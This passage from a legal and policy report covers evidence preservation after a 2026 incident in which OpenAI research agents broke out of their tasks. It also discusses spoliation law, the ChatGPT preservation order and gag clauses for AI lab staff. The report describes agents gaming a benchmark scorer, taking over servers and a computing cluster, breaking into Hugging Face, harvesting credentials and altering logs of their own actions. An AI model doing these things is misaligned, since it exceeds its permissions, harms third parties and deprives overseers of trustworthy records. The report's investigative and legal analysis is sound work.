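| Staff chats | They show who knew of a danger and how managers reacted | Auto-delete timers, closed accounts | Little storage, but much legal review |
| Personal devices | They may hold work messages that exist nowhere else | Lost or replaced phones, disappearing messages | Specialists' time and some loss of privacy |

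The engineer's June warning could turn up in several of these places. The mail system has her message to the security team, and the access logs may show whether anybody opened the server's settings after reading it. If her manager texted a colleague about it, the only copy of those texts may be on a phone. The company can order staff to keep such messages, but it cannot collect a private phone as easily as a laptop it owns. It also has to avoid collecting the phone owner's family messages along with those about the package server.

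Scoring rules are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary code. METR believes OpenAI never switched on the transcript check that the agents were trying to deceive, so the flags the agents already had would have earned a perfect score. Only the settings from that week can confirm this, because the benchmark's current code might contain a different scorer.

The task list and past results are also worth keeping. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in its ExploitGym evaluation have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that impossible or very hard tasks helped to set off the behaviour, but an outsider could check the figures only with the original task list, results and messages.

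The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) requires OpenAI to produce earlier versions of a document together with the current one, and it defines every version that differs in any way as a separate document. Senator Hawley's request also includes source code, training materials and application logs, according to MeriTalk (2026).

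### How much data the agents left behind

The text from the July incident is much smaller than its reputation suggests. METR describes the transcripts of the 1,200 or so agents on the main message board as often "many millions of tokens" long. A token is a piece of text, here assumed to average four characters, or four bytes. If the average transcript had five million tokens, the calculation is:

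1,200 agents × 5,000,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 24 gigabytes

Tripling this to allow for timestamps, formatting and duplicated tool output gives 72 gigabytes. The 70,000 messages and files on the board add little. They took up about 1.2 million of the roughly 20 million entries in a cache, because agents had split the files into fragments. At an assumed 250 bytes per entry, the whole cache comes to 5 gigabytes.

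The total of 77 gigabytes would fit on an ordinary laptop. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, three copies would cost under $60 a year. If the transcripts were ten times longer than assumed, they would still take up less than a terabyte.

A careful hold would cover more than these 1,200 agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and the ones that never joined the board are useful for comparison. Under the same assumptions, transcripts from 30,000 agents would take up about 1.8 terabytes and cost $36 a month to store. If each agent's test container had a 10-gigabyte disk, copies of all 30,000 disks would take up 300 terabytes and cost $6,000 a month.

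Storing checkpoints could cost even more. OpenAI has not published the size of the research model, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. The extra data needed to resume training might bring that to 14 terabytes. A hundred such checkpoints would then cost about $28,000 a month to store, a small expense for a company that can afford to train the model.

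Reading the evidence costs far more than storing the text. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days, mostly to have AI agents analyse the data. Handing the evidence over could also be awkward, because Alabama's standard instructions call for page images, with no more than 1,000 in each folder. At 3,000 characters a page, the 24 gigabytes of transcripts would become eight million pages in 8,000 folders. The Alabama Attorney General can agree to another format, and OpenAI would presumably ask for one.

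With storage this cheap, OpenAI could hardly argue that keeping the transcripts was disproportionate, whatever it costs to read them.

### Containment can destroy evidence

Often the surest way to remove an intruder from a machine is to erase the machine and reinstall its software, but this also erases any evidence the intruder left there. Responders therefore usually disconnect the machine and copy its memory and disk before wiping it. In a large cluster, they may copy a few machines in full and save only the logs from the rest. Even this takes time, during which an intruder with access elsewhere can carry on.

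On 5 July, OpenAI sensibly preserved the compromised Artifactory server's storage before bringing a rebuilt server online early the next day. However, METR reports that OpenAI said the change wiped the cache and erased every message on the old board. Both accounts can be true if the new server started empty and the old storage survives elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report quotes an agent's note from 12 May, so some of the old messages evidently survive, perhaps only in transcripts.

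METR saw little of that earlier material. It received one transcript from before the change and no board activity from 26 June to 6 July. OpenAI assured the researchers that they were missing no critical steps. If the old storage is intact, a court or regulator could check whether that was true.

The choice was harder on 20 July, the day after agents took control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. That day, responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also reinstalled machines and began the rebuild, which included the cluster's database and storage.

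Reinstalling a machine usually erases some of its data, whereas disabling a repository may leave all of its contents in place. OpenAI describes a "controlled process to preserve and remove" files that agents had stored with an outside service. Those files held the Hugging Face credentials that soon connected the two companies' investigations. OpenAI does not mention keeping similar copies of data from the reinstalled machines.

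Leaving evidence where it is can also be dangerous. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory using key material that earlier agents had left in its cache. The same cache held the message board, which OpenAI copied for investigators on 20 July. METR could not rule out that agents had changed or deleted entries the day before. An offline copy made a week earlier would have been safer and more reliable, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the board was.

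### Training can overwrite the model

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Laboratories save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way and often delete older ones to free up space. If training continues after an incident and nobody has preserved the checkpoint involved, the version that caused the harm may no longer exist.

Investigators need more than the model version used in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes questions METR wants such inquiries to answer, including whether particular runs of reinforcement learning encouraged the behaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's own review found that unauthorised probing of infrastructure became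 more common over part of one training run. To test what caused the increase, a researcher would want to give the same tasks to checkpoints from before and after it, and would also need the reward code and training tasks from that period.

OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family by 23 July, though it found another little-used checkpoint on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. This protects the versions OpenAI still had, but it is unclear how many intermediate checkpoints from the relevant training runs had survived until then.

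Preserving evidence also does not give outsiders access to it. METR could not run the research model, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either. The restriction is a reasonable precaution with a model that helped break into another company, but it prevented METR from testing its explanations on the model.

In principle, a laboratory can easily preserve a model and continue training it by setting aside one copy and training another. Whether further training is safe is a separate question. The main burden is securing the stored copy, because a thief could use it to run the same model.

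Some plaintiffs want models destroyed. According to Dataconomy, The New York Times is asking for the destruction of models trained on its articles. A company that faces such a claim and must also preserve evidence should wait for a court's decision before it deletes anything.

### Checking records that agents wrote

METR found that agents had altered some of the records of their own actions. Transcripts remain essential evidence, but investigators need to compare them with logs that the agent could not write to or delete. A network gateway can record connections, for example, and a cloud provider can record changes to accounts.

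The victim's logs are even more independent. Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI's staff were examining. When two companies find the same facts in separate records, the evidence is stronger than either company could provide alone.

Independent logs would also help establish when each action happened. METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct these in the time available. The researchers estimated the timestamps and checked their method against exact ones that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions, so precise records exist for at least some actions. OpenAI will need such records to give Hawley the complete timestamped timeline he requested.

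A cryptographic hash can reveal whether a record has changed. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. Changing one character produces a different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same value. An investigator can hash a transcript when she collects it and again before trial. If the values match, the transcript has not changed. US federal rules of evidence let a qualified person certify a digital copy in this way, so the parties may not need a witness to authenticate it.

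For a log that is still growing, a system can link the hashes. If *r* is a record, *h* its linked hash and *H* the hash function, then each new value is:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Every value depends on the one before it, so anyone who changes record 50 has to recalculate all the later values. An intruder who controls the whole system could do that, so the laboratory should regularly send the latest value to someone outside its systems, such as its law firm.

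Hashes can't show that a record was accurate to begin with. If an agent falsifies an entry before the system hashes it, the hash will match the false entry. Independent logs address that problem, and hashes then protect both sets of records from later tampering.

### The ChatGPT preservation order

The leading case on preserving evidence while protecting privacy is about people's chats with ChatGPT. In January 2025, The New York Times and other news publishers complained in their copyright suit that OpenAI was deleting conversations that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. Judge Wang refused at first to order OpenAI to preserve all conversations. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and what legal obstacles there were to doing so. She still had no clear answer by May.

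In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. It covered temporary chats and responses sent to other companies' software through OpenAI's programming interface (API), according to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025).

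The order named no exempt users, but the court clarified its scope at a later hearing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data, including deleted chats*, the requirement applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and to ordinary API customers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-data-retention agreements. OpenAI put the data under a legal hold and restricted employees' access to it.

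OpenAI (2025) objected at once in a letter to Wang dated 14 May, saying the order would force the company to disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. It also argued that the deleted chats would add nothing useful to the tens of billions it still had, and that keeping them was disproportionate. In its formal objection of 3 June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and unsupported by evidence.

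Wang rejected the first request on 16 May. She had earlier imagined a user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If such users exist, the deleted chats would be more likely than the retained ones to contain the evidence that matters most to the case. She left proportionality open and invited the parties to propose limits or a way to test whether the deleted and retained chats differ.

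Her superior, Judge Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. Dataconomy reports that he also rejected objections based on engineering difficulties and European data-protection law, noting that OpenAI's terms of service allow it to keep data for legal reasons.

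The judges' inference is plausible but weakly supported. People delete chats for many reasons, and a user who has asked about an illness may have a stronger motive than one who has read past a paywall. OpenAI's claim that the deleted chats were redundant was also untested, and nobody could test it once the chats were gone. Keeping a random sample might have made a test possible with far less intrusion. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the law firm Duane Morris says the rulings create a risk of expansive demands but also an opportunity for companies to propose proportionate arrangements. A company that makes such a proposal early has a better chance of avoiding a blanket order.

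The general obligation lasted about four and a half months. In October the parties agreed to end it as of 26 September 2025, through the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also continue to preserve new logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers identified, many of them apparently small news sites. Its ordinary duties under the federal rule on lost electronic data remain in force.

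The publishers still want OpenAI to keep user data from April to September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The period may start in April because OpenAI normally takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some chats that users deleted that month still existed when Wang issued her order. Filings listed in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* show that the case was still active in October 2026.

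The later dispute over sampled logs was about handing data over, and it led to the order for 20 million conversations. That sample ends in November 2024, before the preservation order took effect, so it can't show whether the chats people deleted while the order was in force differed from other chats.

OpenAI's privacy objection would be harder to apply to the agents' transcripts, because no customer wrote them or asked for their deletion. But the transcripts probably contain other people's secrets, since the agents collected Hugging Face users' credentials and read rows from private datasets during the attack. The affected companies can replace the credentials, which removes much of the danger without altering the evidence. To protect the private data, OpenAI could store the transcripts separately and restrict access to them, as it did with deleted chats.

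## What happens when evidence is lost

Some of the July evidence may be permanently lost. In a federal civil case, the consequences depend mostly on Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which governs the loss of electronic data. The harshest penalties require proof that someone intended to keep the evidence from the other side.

### Rule 37(e), question by question

The rule has had its present form since December 2015. Grimm (2015), a federal judge, writes that a court can issue an order under it only after finding that the company should have preserved the data for litigation but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that the data cannot be restored or replaced through further discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial).

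The rule does not itself create a duty to preserve data, so whether a company should have preserved the data depends on when its duty began. OpenAI's duty probably began on 20 July. If a relevant log expired on schedule on 10 July, OpenAI would normally face no penalty, however damaging the log was.

JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation* points out that, under the rule's official notes, reasonable steps to preserve evidence need not be perfect. The notes also excuse losses outside a company's control, such as those caused by a flood or a malicious software attack, but a court may consider how far the company knew of the risk and guarded against it. An AI developer could try this excuse if its own agents deleted logs, but the excuse would be weak if the developer had already seen agents take control of a server, as OpenAI had by 5 July.

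Lost agent transcripts are harder to replace than lost emails, which the recipient often still has. Running the same model on the same task again would probably produce different text. Network logs may show what the agent did, but they don't contain its reasoning.

If the data is gone, the judge considers whether the loss harmed the other side's ability to make its case, which is called prejudice. Prejudice is hard to prove because nobody can read the missing records, and the rule leaves judges to decide who has to prove what. A judge who finds prejudice may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss or stopping the company from offering its own evidence on the same point.

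A judge may impose harsher measures only after finding that the company acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost data was unfavourable to the company, or tell a jury that it may or must presume so (an adverse inference instruction). The judge may also dismiss the company's claims or enter a default judgment, which means the company loses without a trial. None of these measures requires a separate finding of prejudice.

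Even gross negligence is not enough for an adverse inference about lost electronic data. Before 2015, five federal appeals courts had accepted negligence in at least some circumstances, according to the article *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The old law still applies to physical evidence such as a paper notebook. Allman (2020) quotes a description of the intent requirement as the biggest change the 2015 amendments made for electronic data. The requirement makes sense because someone who deliberately destroys a file probably thinks it is harmful, while a jury can learn nothing about a file's contents from its careless loss.

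Intent is hard to prove, but evidence of it can be circumstantial, such as the timing of a deletion or a warning that managers ignored. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that a party only has to show that intent was more likely than not.

State courts have their own rules, and California is suing OpenAI in one. Under California's discovery law, judges normally can't penalize a company for losing data through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems. The appeals court in *Victor Valley* held that this protection ends once litigation is probable. Judges can then choose among penalties without the federal finding of intent, though they usually reserve the most severe for wilful conduct. In Texas, whose attorney general signed the August letter, an adverse inference usually requires intent too. But in *Brookshire Brothers v. Aldridge* (2014),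 the Texas Supreme Court made an exception for a negligent loss that leaves the other side with no meaningful way to present its case.

### Google's deleted chats

The best-known rulings under the rule concern Google's internal chat system, which deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. When Epic Games sued over the Android app store in 2020, Google told employees under the litigation hold to save chats about the case, but it let each employee decide which chats those were and did not check what they did.

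Judge James Donato ruled in March 2023 that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation. He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees from the dispute, but refused to decide the whole case on the basis of the missing chats. At the end of the trial that December, he told jurors they could infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google. They found for Epic, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. It is impossible to know how much the instruction contributed, because the jury had also heard weeks of other evidence.

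Two other judges considered the same practice and imposed no penalty. In the government's case over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was "taken aback" by Google's efforts to avoid a paper trail. He declined to impose sanctions because they would not have changed his finding that Google had broken the law. Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in the advertising case in 2025. Both judges decided the facts themselves, so there was no jury to instruct.

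The invented engineer's chat system deletes messages after 30 days, compared with 24 hours at Google. But if her employer left automatic deletion on after its duty to preserve evidence began, and relied on staff to save relevant messages, it would repeat the conduct that Donato punished.

### Lost data in the copyright cases

News publishers have accused OpenAI several times of losing evidence in their copyright suits. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from a machine the company had provided for the publishers' experts. The publishers' lawyers said they had no reason to think this was intentional, and OpenAI denied that any evidence was lost. Since the experts could repeat their searches, the harm was mainly wasted time and money.

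The latest accusations are more serious. On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say OpenAI did not fully comply with Judge Wang's preservation order, so billions of chat logs were deleted or compressed. They also allege that OpenAI deleted part of the 20-million-conversation sample and made the rest almost useless with about 19 billion automatic redactions.

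The publishers also accuse OpenAI of concealment. They say it had two anonymised collections of about 10 million and 78 million conversations before the litigation began, and had already searched them for copied text. They say it nevertheless told the court for almost two years that such searches would be extremely difficult and expensive.

The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20-million sample and to find that the deleted logs may have contained large amounts of their journalism. Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* that the publishers also want money and special jury instructions. Crane-Newman's newspaper, the New York Daily News, is one of the plaintiffs. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false".

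In its formal reply of 14 August, the company denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). It also argued that the publishers had based their request on routine discovery practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). No ruling on the motion appears to be public.

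Wang's only relevant finding concerns a witness. In March she found that OpenAI had not properly prepared John Vincent Monaco, the engineer it chose to testify on its behalf, and that the lawyers' objections and his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She postponed an earlier request for sanctions and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copied text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

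Those 88 million logs are probably the two collections in the July motion, which hold 10 million and 78 million. They could help both sides. If OpenAI could search them all along, its earlier statements look bad. But they may also replace some of what the deleted logs would have shown, which would weaken the case for a penalty under Rule 37(e). They are an imperfect substitute because the chats that users deleted in 2025 came after the filter.

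The court order may also help the publishers, because a separate provision of Rule 37 lets judges punish a party for disobeying a discovery order even without proof that it meant to deprive anyone of evidence. Courts disagree about whether a party can rely on that provision to avoid the intent requirement when electronic data is lost.

### Disappearing messages

In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued OpenAI and Apple in Texas, claiming that integrating ChatGPT into the iPhone harmed competition. The following February, OpenAI (2026) told the court that xAI had destroyed evidence by conducting its business on Signal and XChat, two messaging services that can delete messages automatically.

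Its main evidence is a sworn statement by xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025. He says Musk set their messages to disappear within a week, that executives used shorter timers for more sensitive subjects, and that nobody told him to preserve anything, although xAI was already in litigation with OpenAI. If true, this would be strong evidence of intent. But he now works for OpenAI, and a court would want to test his account against xAI's settings and other witnesses' testimony.

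OpenAI asked the court to stop the use of disappearing messages for business and to appoint a neutral forensic inspector, leaving the question of harsher penalties until later. On 13 May, a judge told the plaintiffs to search Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX and to finish handing over his XChat and text messages by 3 June (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2026). The order contains no finding that anyone destroyed evidence, and it shows that some XChat messages still existed. Apple has since settled, but the case against OpenAI continues, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

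OpenAI cites other cases involving disappearing messages. In 2022, during Twitter's suit to make Musk complete his purchase of the company, a Delaware judge concluded that Musk's side had probably let relevant Signal messages delete themselves. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2020), a dispute between self-driving car companies, a federal judge ended the case by ruling against the defendants as a penalty. Their chief executive had introduced a disappearing-message app and told staff they had "better" use it.

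Whistleblowers can lose evidence as well. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, was due to testify for several state attorneys general in a trial over social media addiction. The Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed his testimony but warned that his deletion of Signal messages could lead to an adverse inference instruction. Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* reports that she then refused Meta's request for sanctions against the states, calling it a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness". The deletions still gave Meta a way to attack him. An AI engineer who discusses her safety concerns on a disappearing-message app runs the same risk.

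Nobody appears to have publicly accused OpenAI of spoliation over the July 2026 incident. The attorneys general only warned of possible sanctions, and California's complaint about redacted messages and missing details concerns information that OpenAI may still have.

### When deletion is a crime

Destroying evidence can also be a federal crime. Three provisions of Title 18 of the United States Code are the most relevant.

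| Provision | What the person must be trying to obstruct | State of mind | Usual maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1505 | A pending federal agency proceeding, or an inquiry by the House, the Senate or a committee | Corruptly, meaning with an improper purpose | 5 years |
| Section 1512(c) | An official federal proceeding, such as a court case or grand jury, even if it has not begun | Corruptly, and for destroying records, with intent to make them unavailable or unreliable | 20 years |
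| Section 1519 | A matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, even one that is only contemplated | Knowingly, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence it | 20 years |

Section 1505 would probably cover the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI, because one of its clauses covers agency proceedings generally. Its clause on civil investigative demands applies only to antitrust demands from the Justice Department. Representative Casar's letters are unlikely to count as a congressional inquiry, because he wrote as an individual member. Section 1505 does not cover state investigations, but states have their own offences. California, for instance, makes it a misdemeanour to wilfully destroy something one knows is about to be used as evidence in an official investigation.

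Section 1519 could apply earliest. According to the Iowa Attorney General's letter, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI determined that its own models were responsible. Anyone who deleted logs after that report to hinder the FBI could have committed this offence weeks before a state official wrote to the company.

The Supreme Court has narrowed two of these laws. John Yates, a fisherman, had undersized grouper thrown overboard after a federal officer told him to keep them as evidence. Prosecutors charged him under section 1519, which covers any "record, document, or tangible object". In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the court overturned his conviction. The lead opinion limited "tangible object" to things used to record or preserve information, a definition that covers servers but not fish.

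Section 1512(c) prohibits destroying records and also prohibits "otherwise" obstructing a proceeding. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), prosecutors had used the second prohibition against a man accused of joining the crowd that interrupted Congress during the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Supreme Court held that this prohibition requires an attempt to impair the availability or integrity of records, objects or other things used in the proceeding.

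Neither decision would help an engineer who deliberately wiped agent transcripts to keep them from a federal investigation. Transcripts are records, and destroying them is close to the conduct Congress had in mind.

Careless deletion is normally not a crime, because all three offences require a wrongful purpose. The Supreme Court stressed this in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), about an accounting firm whose staff shredded files on the energy company Enron as an investigation approached. It overturned the conviction because the jury instructions allowed jurors to convict without finding that the staff knew they were doing wrong or had a particular proceeding in mind. The court also noted that managers may ordinarily tell employees to follow a valid retention policy. Employees who forget about a deletion timer have no wrongful purpose, but a manager who leaves it running to defeat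 an investigation might.

### A container that expires on 20 July

Suppose the invented engineer's employer learns on the morning of 20 July that its agents broke into another company. At six that evening, a test container holding the agents' transcripts expires on schedule. The letter from the attorneys general arrives on 3 August, and the victim later sues in federal court.

In the first version, the company had made a complete backup at five. The duty to preserve had begun that morning, so the missing letter is no defence. Even if the company was careless in failing to find the timer, Rule 37(e) provides no penalty because the backup replaces the transcripts, and the court can order the company to produce the copy. If the backup had run the night before, the records added during the last day would be missing, and the judge would consider only those. A person who had let the container expire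 to obstruct a federal investigation could still face charges, because section 1512(c) also covers attempts.

In the second version, there is no backup. At ten that morning, the engineer asks the infrastructure team to stop the timer, explaining that lawyers may need the transcripts. Keeping a container with a 10-gigabyte disk would cost about 20 cents a month at $20 per terabyte. If the transcripts were still lost, the company would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps, because it had eight hours' notice and the cost of keeping them was so low.

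The penalty then depends on what happened to her request. If it sat unread in a queue, the company was negligent. The victim's logs may show what the agents did on its servers but not the reasoning that preceded it, so a judge could well find prejudice. The judge could let the jury hear about the ignored request and bar the company from claiming that the transcripts would have helped it, but could not give an adverse inference instruction.

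If a manager had replied that the transcripts should be gone before any regulator asked for them, the judge could infer intent to deprive the victim of them as well. An adverse inference would then be likely, and a default judgment would be possible. If the regulator was a federal agency, the reply might also be evidence of a crime under section 1519.

The hardest case is a manager who read the request and refused it, saying the team was short of disk space. A judge might believe him, but would probably ask why 20 cents of storage mattered on the day the company discovered the break-in. If other containers had received extensions that week, the excuse would look much worse.

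## What a laboratory can forbid its staff to say or keep

The engineer who asked her colleagues to stop the timer may know things that aren't in any surviving file. Whether she can tell anyone outside the company depends partly on what she signed. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids staff from sharing confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is true and based entirely on public facts.

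### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes this description from Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who obtained the agreement. Piper thought the equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

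*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors. A former employee who broke the confidentiality or non-disparagement terms would owe OpenAI all the damages it might suffer.

OpenAI put the restrictions in a "general release", a document in which a departing employee normally just gives up legal claims against the employer. Its original terms allowed 60 days to sign, but it gave some people only seven, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), a commentary on the documents Piper published. OpenAI extended the deadline when they objected.

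Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. In an interview quoted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, he told a journalist that he had "gradually lost trust" in the leadership's ability to handle advanced AI responsibly. Mowshowitz writes that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, which is hard to check because those who signed had promised not to mention it.

Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article, writing that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published incorporation documents from April 2023 for the company that holds OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed them, Business Insider reports, and they gave the company sweeping powers over employees' stakes. His signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

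On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. A company statement quoted by NBC Los Angeles made an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

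Mowshowitz doubts that the letter binds OpenAI, because it was not a new contract and the employees gave nothing in return. But US courts can hold a company to a promise that someone reasonably relied on, so a former employee who spoke out after receiving the letter would have a good defence. His stronger objection is that the letter did not promise to let critics take part in share sales. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so staff could usually sell them only in sales the company organised.

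### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo among them, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, whereas no law yet regulates many of the risks that worried them. The engineer had the same problem in June. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

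1. no agreements that ban criticism over risks, and no use of vested equity to punish it
2. a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
3. freedom to raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that staff protect trade secrets
4. no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

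The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go public.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. It did not adopt the principles, but it did move towards the first one. In August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had voided its non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel equity, as Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports. OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy that October, before any other leading AI company, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that campaigns for such policies. OpenAI says the policy confirms that staff may report to government agencies, including the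 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and California's attorney general.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in 2024 that it was removing them from its standard agreements and had never tied them to equity. He said that anyone who had signed such terms could now say so, though Anthropic would still honour mutual agreements, and that some past agreements had been unclear about whether staff could mention the terms. A commenter replied that at least one agreement had plainly forbidden it. Neel Nanda, who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, then wrote that Anthropic had released him from a "concealed non-disparagement", which supports the commenter's claim.

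Some British employees of Google DeepMind still have a lifetime gag clause in their contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that two researchers who resigned over the company's military work drew attention to it in October 2026. A Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has removed the post-employment part from new hires' contracts, but not from existing ones. UK law voids such a clause where it would stop a protected disclosure. One employee told The Washington Post that an unenforceable clause could still "intimidate people", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

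No major laboratory appears to have accepted the fourth principle. The full text of most current contracts is private, so outsiders must rely largely on company statements and what staff reveal.

OpenAI accused three safety employees it dismissed in autumn 2026 of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to such organisations, KJZZ reports. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property. The dispute is about confidentiality rather than criticism, and dropping a non-disparagement clause does not help much if a company can treat ordinary safety discussions as confidential.

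### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC, which enforces US securities law. Their lawyer wrote to the agency's chair on 1 July, asking for an investigation. He alleged that OpenAI's agreements prohibited employees from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them give up any whistleblower award, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). The SEC pays these awards for information that leads to a large enough case, and they are usually 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.

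The SEC responded to the whistleblowers, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be "stifling" protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements, but this does not clear the company, because the agency rarely says publicly when it opens or closes an investigation.

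### Which contract terms the law overrides

NDAs are generally enforceable in the United States, but several laws limit what they can forbid. Most of these laws protect reports to officials much better than statements to the press.

| Law | What staff may disclose despite a contract | To whom | Statements to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC | Not covered |
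| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Trade secrets, to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer in confidence, or a court under seal | Not covered |
| National Labor Relations Act | Pay and working conditions, when acting with or for colleagues | Colleagues, unions, officials and others | Sometimes covered |
| California's limits on silencing agreements | Unlawful acts in the workplace, and working conditions | Anyone | Covered, with exceptions for trade secrets and other confidential information |

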